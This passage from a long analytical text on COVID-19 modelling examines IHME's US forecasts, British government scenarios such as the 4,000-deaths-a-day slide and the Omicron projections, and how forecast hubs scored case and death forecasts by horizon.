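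They also criticized the forecasts as unstable. Between 27 and 30 March, IHME raised its forecast for New York State from 10,243 deaths to 15,546. Its forecast for Massachusetts rose from 5,625 to 8,219 in five days in April.

Theo Vos of IHME told STAT that such changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds". This is true for New York, where the first range ran from 5,167 to 26,444. The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* reported that Murray said the team was adapting to new data and critiques, and that Daniela Witten, a biostatistician, agreed there was no shame in updating a model.

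The New York forecast kept rising, to 16,262 deaths on 3 April and to 32,132 under the new model of 4 May. The bottom of the May range, 29,248, was above the top of the 27 March range. Revising a forecast is not a fault in itself, but new data should move a well-calibrated forecast up about as often as down.

Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, had a different worry. She told STAT that people would credit the government's response for the drop from early, higher projections to fewer than 70,000 deaths, even though the predictions had been shaky from the start. (The highest of those projections, 100,000 to 240,000 deaths, was the White House's own range, although Axios and others attributed it to IHME.) The resulting complacency could let the epidemic grow again. KFF Health News' *Administration Latched Onto Model That Predicted Far Rosier Outbreak Outcome*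 (2020) cites Politico's reporting that the 60,000 figure partly shaped the administration's response. If the forecast encouraged governors to reopen, it helped push deaths above its own prediction. The forecast's influence is hard to establish because the White House wanted to reopen anyway.

### The change of model in May

On 4 May IHME (2020) combined its death curve with a model of how the disease spreads from person to person. The new version used data on mobility, testing, population density and temperature, and could project a resurgence after states eased their rules. Its forecast of US deaths rose from 72,400 to 134,475. Murray told reporters that the main reason for the increase was "premature relaxation of social distancing", according to KFF Health News' *Internal Trump Administration Model Projects Deaths Nearly Doubling As States Relax Restrictions*. IHME expected 31 states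 to have eased their rules by 11 May.

IHME gave a fuller explanation on 20 May in *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020). Emmanuela Gakidou, one of the lead modellers, again said the main reason was the failed assumption that states would keep strict distancing through May. She added that peaks in many places were proving flatter and longer than IHME had expected. This second reason is unrelated to reopening. *COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, by the IHME COVID-19 Forecasting Team and Hay, describes the full transmission model with several scenarios that IHME adopted in the summer.

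### Was it a forecast or a conditional projection?

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder, a visiting fellow at IHME in 2010, thinks the critics misread the model. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder 2021) argues that the early April output was a conditional projection of deaths under strict distancing. The heading on IHME's website was "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and IHME's first paper asked how many people would die "assuming social distancing measures are maintained". A forecaster would also need to argue that every state would impose such measures, and IHME never did. By April anyone following American politics knew that many states would not.

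On this reading, the actual toll cannot show that the model was wrong, because the country did not do what the projection assumed. The model also could not help anyone decide when to relax distancing, because it covered only one scenario. And the public missed that 60,000 deaths was close to the best case. Schroeder calculates that if the model was accurate, failing to distance strictly caused about 47,000 deaths by the end of May, the difference between the actual 107,000 and the projected 60,000.

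IHME's Murray wrote on 5 April that deaths would be higher if states relaxed or failed to act. The institute's modellers said they often gave Birx's team the same caution, according to a July press report quoted by Digby's Blog (2020). Aravkin writes that the shape of the curve required distancing to stay in place. CDC printed that assumption beside IHME's figures in its *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020).

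But Murray also answered critics by saying "We were willing to make a forecast", and expressed surprise that most states had not imposed the measures the model assumed. Schroeder acknowledges this. IHME built the model to help hospitals plan, and hospitals need to know how many patients will actually arrive. It replaced the model once states began to reopen, although a conditional projection does not become wrong when its condition fails. On 17 April it used its curves to estimate when states could safely ease restrictions, a use that Schroeder's reading rules out. It named 4 May for Vermont, West Virginia, Montana and Hawaii, provided that they had strong testing and contact tracing. Those dates depended on when infections would fall below one per million people, and therefore on the steep decline of the bell-shaped curve.

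Schroeder is right that the national toll alone cannot refute a conditional projection. Places that met the condition are a better test. New York State's stay-at-home order took effect on 22 March and New York City began to reopen only on 8 June, yet the early forecasts for the state were far too low. Europe is a second test, because IHME raised its forecasts there in its 4 May update, before it had applied the new model to them.

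| Country | Previous forecast | Forecast of 4 May | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 27,100 | 40,555 | 50% |
| Germany | 6,922 | 8,543 | 23% |
| France | 25,096 | 28,859 | 15% |
| Italy | 27,777 | 31,458 | 13% |
| Spain | 25,231 | 27,727 | 10% |

France was still in lockdown, and Italy and Spain were only starting to lift theirs. Britain had just begun to count deaths outside hospitals, which explains part of its increase. The curve was too low in countries that had taken the measures it assumed, though by much less than in the United States.

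With strict distancing, the United States would therefore probably have had more than 60,000 deaths, and the lack of it probably caused fewer than the 47,000 deaths Schroeder attributes to it. Schroeder defends 60,000 as reasonable by pointing to Germany, which has about a quarter of the American population and lost 9,000 people in its first wave. Scaling Italy's forecast to the American population gives about 170,000. The number of people already infected when the distancing orders began seems to matter at least as much as the orders.

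### The White House cubic and the Indian chart

IHME at least published its assumptions. In the same spring two governments used simpler curves with less explanation.

Kevin Hassett, an economist and former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, led a small team that built its own model of the epidemic. He had no background in infectious diseases, according to a Washington Post report in KFF Health News' *A Story Of Desperation And Dysfunction*. In early May, White House officials referred to a "cubic model" from the council that reportedly showed deaths reaching zero by 15 May, according to the blog Balloon Juice.

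A cubic is a polynomial with terms up to t³. Beyond the data the t³ term dominates, so a cubic that has begun to bend downwards keeps falling ever faster. The equation includes nothing about the disease or policy. The council described its curve as an aid to visualizing the data, but readers naturally took the part beyond the data for a prediction. In mid-May, well over a thousand Americans a day were still dying of COVID-19.

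At an official briefing on 24 April 2020, a month into India's national lockdown, V. K. Paul, a member of the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, showed a curve on which new cases peaked in early May and reached zero on 16 May. India reported about 4,000 new cases on 16 May, and more than 90,000 a day at the peak in September. The lockdown was still in force on 16 May, though the government had loosened it in early May and testing had expanded. Few infections from the looser period could have reached the counts by then, so most of the curve's error arose under the policy it was meant to describe. Paul later said that nobody had predicted zero cases by a particular date, and apologized for the misunderstanding.

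## Britain's public COVID-19 warnings, 2020 and 2021

Britain's scientific advisers usually said in advance that their figures were not predictions, whereas the Indian official whose curve reached zero on 16 May 2020 had to explain afterwards that it was not a prediction. Four times in 2020 and 2021, the advisers published alarming conditional figures for the weeks ahead, and each time critics later compared the figures with what happened. Most of the modelling came from SPI-M-O, a group of university and government modellers that reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE).

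### Fifty thousand cases a day

On 21 September 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of reported UK cases, which had reached about 3,060 a day by 15 September. The chart continued into October on the assumption that cases would double every seven days, reaching about 49,000 a day on 13 October. Vallance twice said the chart was "not a prediction" and called continued doubling "quite a big if", according to the transcript, *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Vallance and Whitty, 2020). He also said that 50,000 cases a day would lead to 200 or more deaths a day by mid-November.

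Vallance also said that measures already in place should slow the growth, so he did not expect the outcome shown on his chart, even if the government did nothing more.

On 12 October, Prime Minister Boris Johnson said that cases had quadrupled in four weeks, according to Rev's *Boris Johnson Lockdown Announcement Transcript October 12* (2020). Weekly doubling would have multiplied them by sixteen. Quadrupling from the chart's starting level gives roughly 12,000 cases a day, a quarter of the 49,000.

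New restrictions explain little of that gap. The government announced a package of them in the week of the briefing and was also tightening local lockdowns, as Johnson said on 30 September in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). But infections took about ten days to appear in the case counts, so the package could hardly have affected the counts before the start of October. By 2 October, weekly doubling would already have raised cases more than fivefold, a larger rise than Johnson reported ten days later. Almost from the beginning, then, growth must have been slower than the weekly doubling in the chart.

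Slower estimates were available at the time. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact pointed out that SAGE, which Vallance co-chaired, put growth at 2 to 7 per cent a day. At 7 per cent, cases would have reached about 21,600 on 13 October. A fourfold rise in four weeks is 5 per cent a day, which is within SAGE's range. Vallance had some reason to think the range was out of date, because it described the previous few weeks and two other sources suggested a doubling time near seven days. But he chose a rate from the fast end of the estimates and gave the public no slower alternative. Johnson told Parliament the next day that the doubling time could be between seven and twenty days.

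The chart plotted reported cases, which had always caught only some infections, so estimates of total infections are not a fair test of it. Slides that the UK Government (2020) showed on 16 October gave three estimates of daily infections in England, ranging from 22,700 to 74,000, so 50,000 infections a day was a reasonable guess by then. A fair test follows one series over time. In the Office for National Statistics survey, daily infections rose roughly four to six times, from the 6,000 that Vallance quoted in September to between 22,700 and 38,200 in early October.

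Deaths reached about 200 a day two weeks earlier than Vallance had suggested. Registered COVID-19 deaths in England and Wales averaged 197 a day in the week to 30 October, as Simon Clarke of the University of Reading noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020). Far fewer than 50,000 cases a day had been reported a month before. Two hundred deaths from 50,000 cases is 0.4 per cent, which is plausible as a share of infections but too low as a share of reported cases. The warning's case and death figures seem to have rested on different meanings of "case".

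Press reports treated the condition in different ways. The Independent's *Deaths will rise to hundreds a day* kept Vallance's statement that the figures were not a prediction. The German broadcaster DW's *Coronavirus* (2020) opened by saying that Britain could see 50,000 cases a day "on its current trajectory", which presents a doubtful condition as a description of the present. Ed Conway of Sky News calculated that Britain would report about 10,000 cases a day by mid-October if it followed France and Spain. Full Fact objected that limited testing made reported cases in those countries a poor guide to their epidemics. The objection is right about infections, but Conway's figure was a much better forecast of reported cases than the chart's.

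### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England, to run from 5 November to 2 December. Before he spoke, Vallance presented a slide with four curves of daily deaths through the winter, the highest of them passing 4,000. The slide, included in the UK Government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020), was headed "England daily deaths if no changes in policy or behaviour" and carried a note in capitals that these were scenarios, not predictions or forecasts. Smaller type dated the work to the week commencing 9 October.

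The curves were therefore about three weeks old, and England had since introduced three tiers of local restrictions. The modellers were drafting a new "reasonable worst case", a deliberately pessimistic scenario for hospitals and departments to plan against. They assumed that R would be 1.3 to 1.5 and that the tiers would have minimal impact, as Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown*. Vallance later told MPs that the groups had also allowed for R to rise by 10 per cent over the winter.

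R had since fallen, to between 1.1 and 1.3 in the last week of October, according to another slide from the same briefing cited in Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?*. In the SIR model the growth rate r equals γ(R − 1), so a fall in R from 1.4 to 1.2 halves the growth rate.

Anyone could check the start of the curves at once. *SAGE models overestimation of deaths* (Howdon and Heneghan, 2020), published two days after the briefing, gives each model's value for 1 November, read off the chart. The peaks of the lower three curves come from Reaction.

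| Model | Deaths on 1 November | Winter peak |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 | over 4,000 |
| Imperial College London | 486 | 2,700 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 | 2,000 |
| Warwick | 234 | 1,900 |
| Actual | just over 200 | – |

The curve behind the 4,000 figure was about five times too high before the lockdown started. The two lowest curves started close to the actual number of deaths. Ferguson said that hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days. At that rate, 200 deaths a day would pass 2,000 before the end of December, so the peaks of those two curves were reasonable projections if growth continued unchanged for two months.

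It is less clear whether growth would have stayed unchanged. The Department of Health and Social Care's *REACT-1 study of coronavirus transmission* (2020), based on swab tests of random samples of people in England, reports an R of 1.56 for 16 to 25 October and 0.85 for 26 October to 2 November. If the second figure is right, the epidemic had stopped growing before the lockdown. But that figure covers only eight days, and England then locked down, so nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise. The January 2021 peak in deaths does not test the scenarios either, because by then that lockdown had ended and a more transmissible variant had spread.

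The figure of 4,000 deaths a day was repeated with fewer of its conditions each time, and most of the public heard only the number. The modellers had assumed a range for R, a winter increase and tiers that barely worked, and had intended the scenario to be pessimistic. The slide gave the conditions only as "no changes in policy or behaviour". On 31 October, Johnson said the scientists' models "now suggest that unless we act" deaths could run at several thousand a day. This wording obscured the age of the work and its assumption that England's latest action would achieve almost nothing.

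Three days later, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer (*UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). One MP told Vallance that most people would remember the figure of 4,000 deaths a day from such a graph. Vallance said he had presented the graph as an older scenario and regretted it if that had not been clear. He directed the committee to SPI-M-O's six-week projections, which the modelling groups had agreed on and which had closely matched recent data. These showed deaths reaching first-wave levels around mid-December if nothing changed. Whitty said he had never used projections beyond six weeks to advise a minister, but the committee also heard that the prime minister had seen the longer graph.

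The government found an error in the ranges on the six-week slides, and correcting it cut the upper limits for deaths and hospital admissions by a third, according to City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*. The new upper limit for deaths was 1,010 a day on 8 December.

The statistics regulator criticised the government's lack of openness. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2020), it said that Johnson had referred to the reasonable worst case although the government had not openly shared the data and assumptions behind it. The sources for the slides had also come out three days late. The regulator's director general wrote to Vallance, in *Ed Humpherson to Sir Patrick Vallance*, that governments that refer publicly to a model should publish its outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same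 time. A health minister, Lord Bethell, told the House of Lords that the regulator was "100% right", as Hansard's *Monday 9th November 2020* (2020) records. If the government had followed that rule on 31 October, reporters could have seen that evening that the curves allowed for almost no effect from the tiers.

### Reopening in July 2021

England planned to drop its remaining social-distancing rules on 19 July 2021, while the Delta variant was spreading through a partly vaccinated population. The central scenarios in SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 7 July, assumed that the government would never bring restrictions back and that people would not become more careful as infections rose. The summary stressed that nobody could predict how behaviour would change, but it also said prevalence would almost certainly stay "extremely high" until at least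 the end of the summer. Its range for daily hospital admissions was about 100 to 10,000. On the eve of reopening, Ferguson told the BBC that 100,000 cases a day were "almost inevitable".

Reported cases had just peaked when the rules ended. Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell report in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* that the seven-day average was 44,876 on 16 July 2021, three days earlier, and around 30,000 from August to November. Daily hospital admissions peaked at about 1,000.

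The condition about policy held, but the one about behaviour did not. In what newspapers called the "pingdemic", a phone app told large numbers of people to isolate because they had been near a case. That December, SPI-M-O wrote that the pingdemic and a significant change in behaviour had coincided with the sharp reversal and might have caused it. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, said in *In defence of Sage's models* that July's increase might also have been smaller if England had gone out of the European Championship early.

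The scenarios that allowed for continued caution came closest. The University of Warwick's *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity* (2021) projected a peak of 668 admissions a day if people gave up their precautions slowly, and 2,490 if they did so abruptly. The actual peak was between the two. Medley described the outcome as at the bottom end of the range.

Streicher and colleagues compare planning with a range of 100 to 10,000 to planning a party for between 100 and 10,000 guests, which seems fair. Their complaint about "extremely high" prevalence is harder to settle, because the phrase has no number in it and could describe 30,000 cases a day. They also found that admissions ran above SPI-M-O's upper limit until about the end of July. Behaviour after reopening cannot explain this, since SPI-M-O had written that infections to date already determined admissions for the next two to three weeks.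 Its range was too narrow in the short term, when the reporting lag should have made forecasting easiest, and too wide to be useful after that.

### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

By mid-December 2021 infections with the new Omicron variant were doubling about every two days. England was under "Plan B", a light set of restrictions. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) summarised two university groups' modelling of what would happen under Plan B or under stricter rules equivalent to those at two stages of the reopening earlier that year.

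| Measures | Peak daily admissions | Peak daily deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 2 | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 1 (strictest) | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |

A note above the table said that the figures were not forecasts or predictions. The cabinet met before Christmas and added no restrictions. Deaths in England peaked at a seven-day average of 202 a day, which was a third of the lowest figure for Plan B and matched the modellers' best case under the strictest rules.

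The modellers did not yet know how severe Omicron was. According to SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021), the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine assumed that it was intrinsically as severe as Delta, because there was no robust evidence otherwise, while Warwick tried values from 10 to 100 per cent of Delta's severity. Vallance cited that range in reply to critics in The Times' *It's not true COVID-19 modellers look only at worst outcomes* (2021). Even at 20 per cent of Delta's severity, Warwick's model had admissions peaking at 3,000 to 9,000 a day, above what happened. SPI-M-O reasoned that a variant so mild would have to be much more transmissible to explain its observed growth, and would therefore infect many more people.

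The upper limits for deaths and admissions are also hard to reconcile. Six thousand deaths a day with at most 10,000 admissions a day would mean that about 60 per cent of hospital patients died, unless many people died outside hospital. Streicher and colleagues put the share of hospital patients who died at 43 per cent in England's first wave, 32 per cent in the Alpha wave, 16 per cent in the Delta wave and 10 per cent in the Omicron wave. No scenario in SPI-M-O's table had more than 10,000 admissions a day, so the mismatch remains despite SPI-M-O's warning that the ranges did not come from any single scenario.

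Omicron had already peaked in parts of South Africa. Pieter Streicher took the peak in deaths in Gauteng province, scaled it up for the British population and for uncounted deaths, and on 19 December posted a worst case equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England. SPI-M-O had noted shorter hospital stays in South Africa but doubted that they would carry over to a country with a different age structure, vaccines and history of infection. Streicher's figure was much closer to the actual deaths, but it was a single forecast, and he co-wrote the evaluation of it. IHME had also borrowed another place's curve, using Wuhan's as a template for American states, and its forecasts were poor.

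### When a scenario comes true

Streicher and colleagues argue that the difference between a projection and a forecast no longer matters once the scenario happens. SPI-M-O projected what would follow if England reopened and what would follow if it stayed on Plan B, and England did both. Once it had, they say, the projections were forecasts and critics could score them that way.

Medley had already written that comparing a scenario with the outcome is like commissioning a picture of a cat, adopting a dog and then complaining that the picture is wrong. This is a valid reply to the critics of October 2020, because England locked down and so never followed the path on the slide. It is not a valid reply on Plan B, because the government adopted the policy that the scenario assumed.

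A scenario includes assumptions about behaviour as well as the rules in force. SPI-M-O's Omicron models did not try to predict how people would change their behaviour in response to risk. If people saw cases soaring and stayed at home before Christmas, one condition of the scenario failed even though Plan B continued. SPI-M-O had warned on 15 December that voluntary changes could make a big difference in either direction. This is a legitimate defence of the models, but it was weaker than it had been in July, because by December the modellers had themselves concluded that spontaneous caution had probably held admissions between 500 and 1,000 a day for five months. People's reaction to danger was by then part of the status quo in the looser sense, so a scenario that left it out did not describe England as it was.

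Governments can choose whether to impose restrictions, and people can choose whether to go out, but nobody chooses how severe a variant is. The modellers had to estimate Omicron's severity, so a wrong value was an error in the projection, not a condition that did not hold. Streicher and colleagues seem right on this point.

The modellers reply that they could not delay the estimate. SPI-M-O expected good evidence on severity to take four to six weeks. Medley and several colleagues wrote in The Spectator that policymakers prefer uncertain results now to precise ones that arrive too late to act on. The evidence still came quickly. By 22 December, SPI-M-O (2021) had early estimates from South Africa, Scotland and England, though it considered them imprecise. In early January, the University of Warwick (2022) greyed out the scenarios that no longer fitted hospital data. On 12 January, SPI-M-O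 reported that the expected rise in admissions among older people had not appeared, in a statement that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) has published.

Defenders of the scenarios also point to their purpose. Fraser Nelson, editor of The Spectator, asked Medley on Twitter why the group had not shown milder outcomes. According to the magazine, Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model," and added that decision-makers are generally interested only in situations where they have to make decisions. Critics took this as proof of bias. Sam Freedman of the Institute for Government, in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, called that an unfortunate misunderstanding, but granted that Medley had made it easy to misread him.

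Medley's remark means that the published ranges should not be read as prediction intervals. If modellers leave out futures in which the government can safely do nothing, the bottom of their range is the mildest case that still calls for a decision, and the actual outcome can easily fall below it. Ministers may have understood this. *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* reports that Medley told Nelson a year later that the modellers had made sure the people they were talking to understood it. The public had only the table, and "600 to 6,000" looks like a forecast with error bars. SPI-M-O had explained on 19 December that it could not say which scenarios were most likely, but the government did not publish that explanation until 23 December.

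In *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist who contributed to about forty SPI-M-O reports, traces the assumption to the predictions people know best. Predictions about the weather or a roulette wheel can ignore how people respond, because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather and betting on red does not change the wheel, but people's responses do change the course of an epidemic. Kucharski compares a scenario to the odds a poker player works out before deciding whether to call a bet. A player who folds because the odds are bad does not complain afterwards that the analysis wrongly predicted a loss. Nor would it help to tell the player "I reckon you're going to fold", because a model that assumes people will always avert disaster cannot be used to warn of one.

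The analogy explains why SPI-M-O was right not to guess what the cabinet would do, but it also partly supports the critics. A player who calls the bet can compare the odds with the result. One lost hand proves little, but if the odds come with a range and the result falls far outside it, the calculation was probably wrong.

Kucharski identifies only one clear forecast that he led during the pandemic, and it was conditional. In early May 2021, his team predicted that Delta would make up the majority of sequenced British cases by mid-May if it was as transmissible as they estimated and reopening went ahead as planned. The government took the next step of reopening on 17 May, as planned, and Delta became dominant. By July, SPI-M-O's scenarios assumed that it was.

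The forecast was also easier than a forecast of case numbers. It looked only about two weeks ahead, so most of the infections that would determine the result had already happened or soon would. It also predicted the new variant's share, not its case numbers. Suppose the old variant has a transmission rate β of 0.12 a day, the new one 0.18, and people recover at a rate γ of 0.12. The new variant then grows by 6 per cent a day while the old one is flat. If people cut their contacts by a third, the new variant stops growing, and a forecast of its case numbers that ignored the change would be wrong. But the old variant now shrinks by 4 per cent a day, so the new one's share keeps rising, though somewhat more slowly.

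## How many weeks ahead COVID-19 forecasts held

Kucharski's forecast that Delta would become dominant in Britain extended about two weeks ahead. Forecasts of COVID-19 case counts also held for roughly two weeks at most, while forecasts of deaths held for up to four. Most of the evidence comes from forecast hubs, where many teams forecast the same numbers on the same dates and the organisers score the results.

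### How a hub collects and scores forecasts

Each week the teams in a hub submit forecasts for fixed targets, such as the number of new cases in Germany in each of the next four weeks. Because they submit before the outcome is known, they can't tune a model to fit it. CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the American hub in April 2020, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. A German-Polish hub followed that June, and ECDC started a European one in April 2021. The organisers combine the submissions into an *ensemble*, usually by taking their median.

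The hubs compare every model with a baseline that repeats the last weekly count for each week ahead. This baseline is hard to beat when cases are flat.

Most teams give a median and 11 prediction intervals. The usual score for such a forecast is the *weighted interval score* (WIS), and lower is better. For a single interval from l to u that should miss a share α of outcomes, and an outcome y, the interval score is

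IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·(distance by which y falls outside the interval).

The first term charges the forecaster for a wide interval, and the second charges for a miss. The WIS combines the 11 interval scores with the error of the median, m:

WIS = (1/11.5) · (½|y − m| + Σ (α/2)·IS).

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 100 cases and one interval, a 50 per cent interval from 80 to 120. If 150 cases occur, the interval score is 40 + 4 × 30 = 160. The divisor for one interval is 1.5, so the WIS is (25 + 40)/1.5, or about 43. A forecaster who gave only the number 100 would score the plain error, 50. If exactly 100 cases occur, the forecast with the interval scores about 7 and the single number scores 0. On average, forecasters get the lowest scores by reporting the uncertainty they really have.

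The WIS is in units of cases or deaths, so scores for different countries are not comparable. Dividing a model's score by the baseline's gives a relative WIS, and a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

### Cases and deaths by horizon

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored about 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Seven of 22 models beat the baseline for individual states, and 11 did so nationally. The prediction intervals were much too narrow. Only one model's 95 per cent intervals contained at least 90 per cent of outcomes at all three levels (county, state and national), and some models' intervals contained as few as 23 per cent. Scores and coverage were both worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

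The failures were most common in the weeks when people most wanted a forecast. As the winter wave began in November 2020, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories even one week ahead. When Omicron arrived in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the interval in most places at every horizon, and CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts that month. The reporting lag protects a short forecast only from changes that come after the forecast date, and Omicron was already spreading when the teams submitted, though it was still too small a share of cases to change the totals much.

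The European hub's ensemble did little better for British cases in the summer of 2021. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that its 50 per cent intervals covered 38 per cent of outcomes and its 90 per cent intervals covered 69 per cent. Cases peaked on 17 July, just before England dropped its remaining rules, and both the ensemble and a panel of human forecasters predicted far too many cases for the next three weeks. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that Australia's national ensemble also tended to overshoot peaks, though its four-week intervals in the autumn of 2022 were wide enough to include them.

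The German-Polish hub gives the clearest comparison of cases with deaths. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) covers October to December 2020, and its follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), covers January to April 2021. The table shows the ensemble's WIS divided by the baseline's, calculated from the scores in both studies.

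| Target | Autumn 2020, 1 week | Autumn 2020, 2 weeks | Early 2021, 1 week | Early 2021, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Cases, Poland | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Deaths, Germany | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Deaths, Poland | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

By the second week, the ensemble had lost much of its advantage over the baseline for cases, but it had kept or increased its advantage for deaths. The one- and two-week horizons were actually 5 and 12 days, because teams used data up to Monday and the target weeks ended on Saturday.

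The gap widened at longer horizons. With both periods pooled, the ensemble did not beat the baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead. Its 95 per cent intervals for cases at four weeks contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. For deaths, coverage at four weeks was close to the intended level.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they come later, about 18 days after infection on the figures used earlier. Most people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, and many are already in the case counts. A forecaster can take recent cases, apply the share that end in death and shift the result by the delay. When cases start to rise or fall, the forecast of deaths does too. In February 2021 the German-Polish ensemble predicted the rise in Polish deaths that began in early March, although it predicted a shorter one. There is no early signal this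 good for cases. Mobility data, insurance claims and web searches have improved case forecasts only modestly.

Forecasting deaths from case counts works only as long as the share of cases that end in death holds steady. In Germany in late 2020, total cases were flat, but cases among the oldest people kept rising. Most models ignored age and forecast too few deaths for several weeks.

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 61 models that forecast American deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. The error grew by an average of 8 per cent with each added week, though much faster in some models than in others. At that average rate, a four-week forecast had about a quarter more error than a one-week forecast. The German-Polish ensemble's average error for German cases in autumn 2020 more than tripled from one-week to two-week forecasts.

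### Germany and Poland, October to December 2020

Bracher and colleagues registered their scoring rules on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they could not choose a favorable test afterwards. Thirteen teams from five countries took part over ten weeks.

According to Bracher and colleagues, both governments tightened their measures in that time. Poland restricted gatherings nationwide on 10 October, closed restaurants and some schools on 24 October, and shut shopping centres on 7 November. Germany closed restaurants and limited contacts between households on 2 November, and began a full lockdown on 16 December. Poland also eased its testing rules on 31 October, requiring one symptom instead of four, and Germany announced stricter testing criteria on 3 November.

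Most of the models assumed that interventions would stay constant, and Bracher and colleagues call the output of these models "baseline projections". Only three models included anticipated policy changes, and one of those did so occasionally.

The forecasts of 19 October for Germany ranged from a return to the low counts of earlier weeks to continued exponential growth. Several models predicted the rise. In the week ending 7 November, cases grew more slowly than almost every model had predicted, and they levelled off. Most models and the ensemble overshot through the first half of November, by more two weeks ahead than one week ahead.

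The closures of 2 November can hardly explain the first of these misses, because few people infected after that date could have been counted by 7 November. The testing change came a day after the closures but would have lowered the counts sooner. Laboratories may also have been running out of capacity. Germany's public health institute warned that figures for 9 to 15 November were not fully comparable with earlier ones. Some of the apparent turn therefore probably came from a change in counting, as in Hubei in February, and a model with a term for restaurant closures would still have missed it.

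EpiExpert, Epi1Ger and EpiNow2 adjusted to the flatter curve faster than the other approaches. EpiExpert averaged predictions that experts and amateurs entered on a website. These people read the news, so they could allow for closures before the counts showed any effect. Epi1Ger and EpiNow2 had no term for interventions. Models that extend a recent growth rate tended to overshoot more. DELPHI, an MIT model that allowed for changing interventions, scored more than twice as badly as the baseline for German cases two weeks ahead. Its score includes penalties for weeks with no submitted forecast, but trying to include policy did not guarantee a better forecast.

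Cases in Poland peaked in the week ending 15 November. The ensemble's one-week forecast for the following week was so high that its prediction interval barely included the actual count. A week later most models were forecasting well again. On 24 November Poland added 22,000 old cases to its records at once. Only two teams, both Polish, accounted for this in their forecasts.

In the autumn the organisers decided that case forecasts more than 12 days ahead depended too heavily on measures that nobody yet knew about. They kept collecting three- and four-week forecasts but removed them from the default view of the public website. They had adopted the four-week horizon from death forecasts, and it had seemed reasonable for cases in the summer, when infections were few and the rules hardly changed.

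### January to April 2021, when the rules were steadier

Restrictions in both countries stayed strict and fairly stable for most of the follow-up study. Forecasts improved, as we would expect if policy changes were a large part of the problem, and most models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead. Cases also moved in long, steady runs, which are easier to extrapolate. For German cases two weeks ahead, a simple rule that extended last week's growth whenever the last three counts had moved in the same direction scored 14,679, compared with 12,734 for the ensemble and 17,330 for the baseline (lower is better).

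The models still failed to predict the upturn at the end of February, when the Alpha variant started a new wave. German laboratories had reported Alpha's growing share, but the samples were patchy, and only two teams added a second variant to their German models, both from 1 March. One team's forecast went from the most optimistic in the hub to the most pessimistic within a week. Stable policy is therefore not enough for a curve to stay accurate, because the total combined a shrinking epidemic with a growing one, as with AIDS in the 1980s.

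Poland's third wave peaked in the week ending 3 April. Most models and the ensemble forecast further growth, but two Polish models that simulate individual people, MOCOS and ICM, forecast a decline. Their teams had expected the tighter restrictions of 27 March and knew from earlier Polish measures roughly what effect they would have. Over the whole period, MOCOS's two-week forecasts of Polish cases scored 30 per cent better than the ensemble's. This is only one good result, from two models with local knowledge. The peak fell at Easter, when reporting was unreliable, and both teams also attributed the decline partly to the season.

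Judging models only on such turning points would make a model that always predicts a turn look accurate. One German model was the first to forecast the rise of late February, but earlier in the same decline it had forecast turning points that did not happen.

### When the model includes policy: the Covasim test

Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, checked forecasts from Covasim, a mechanistic model that takes policy as an input and simulates 100,000 people who meet at home, at school, at work and in the community. In the summer of 2020, the team used it to project cases from 15 September to 31 October in 72 places in ten countries, to help choose sites for a trial of Janssen's vaccine.

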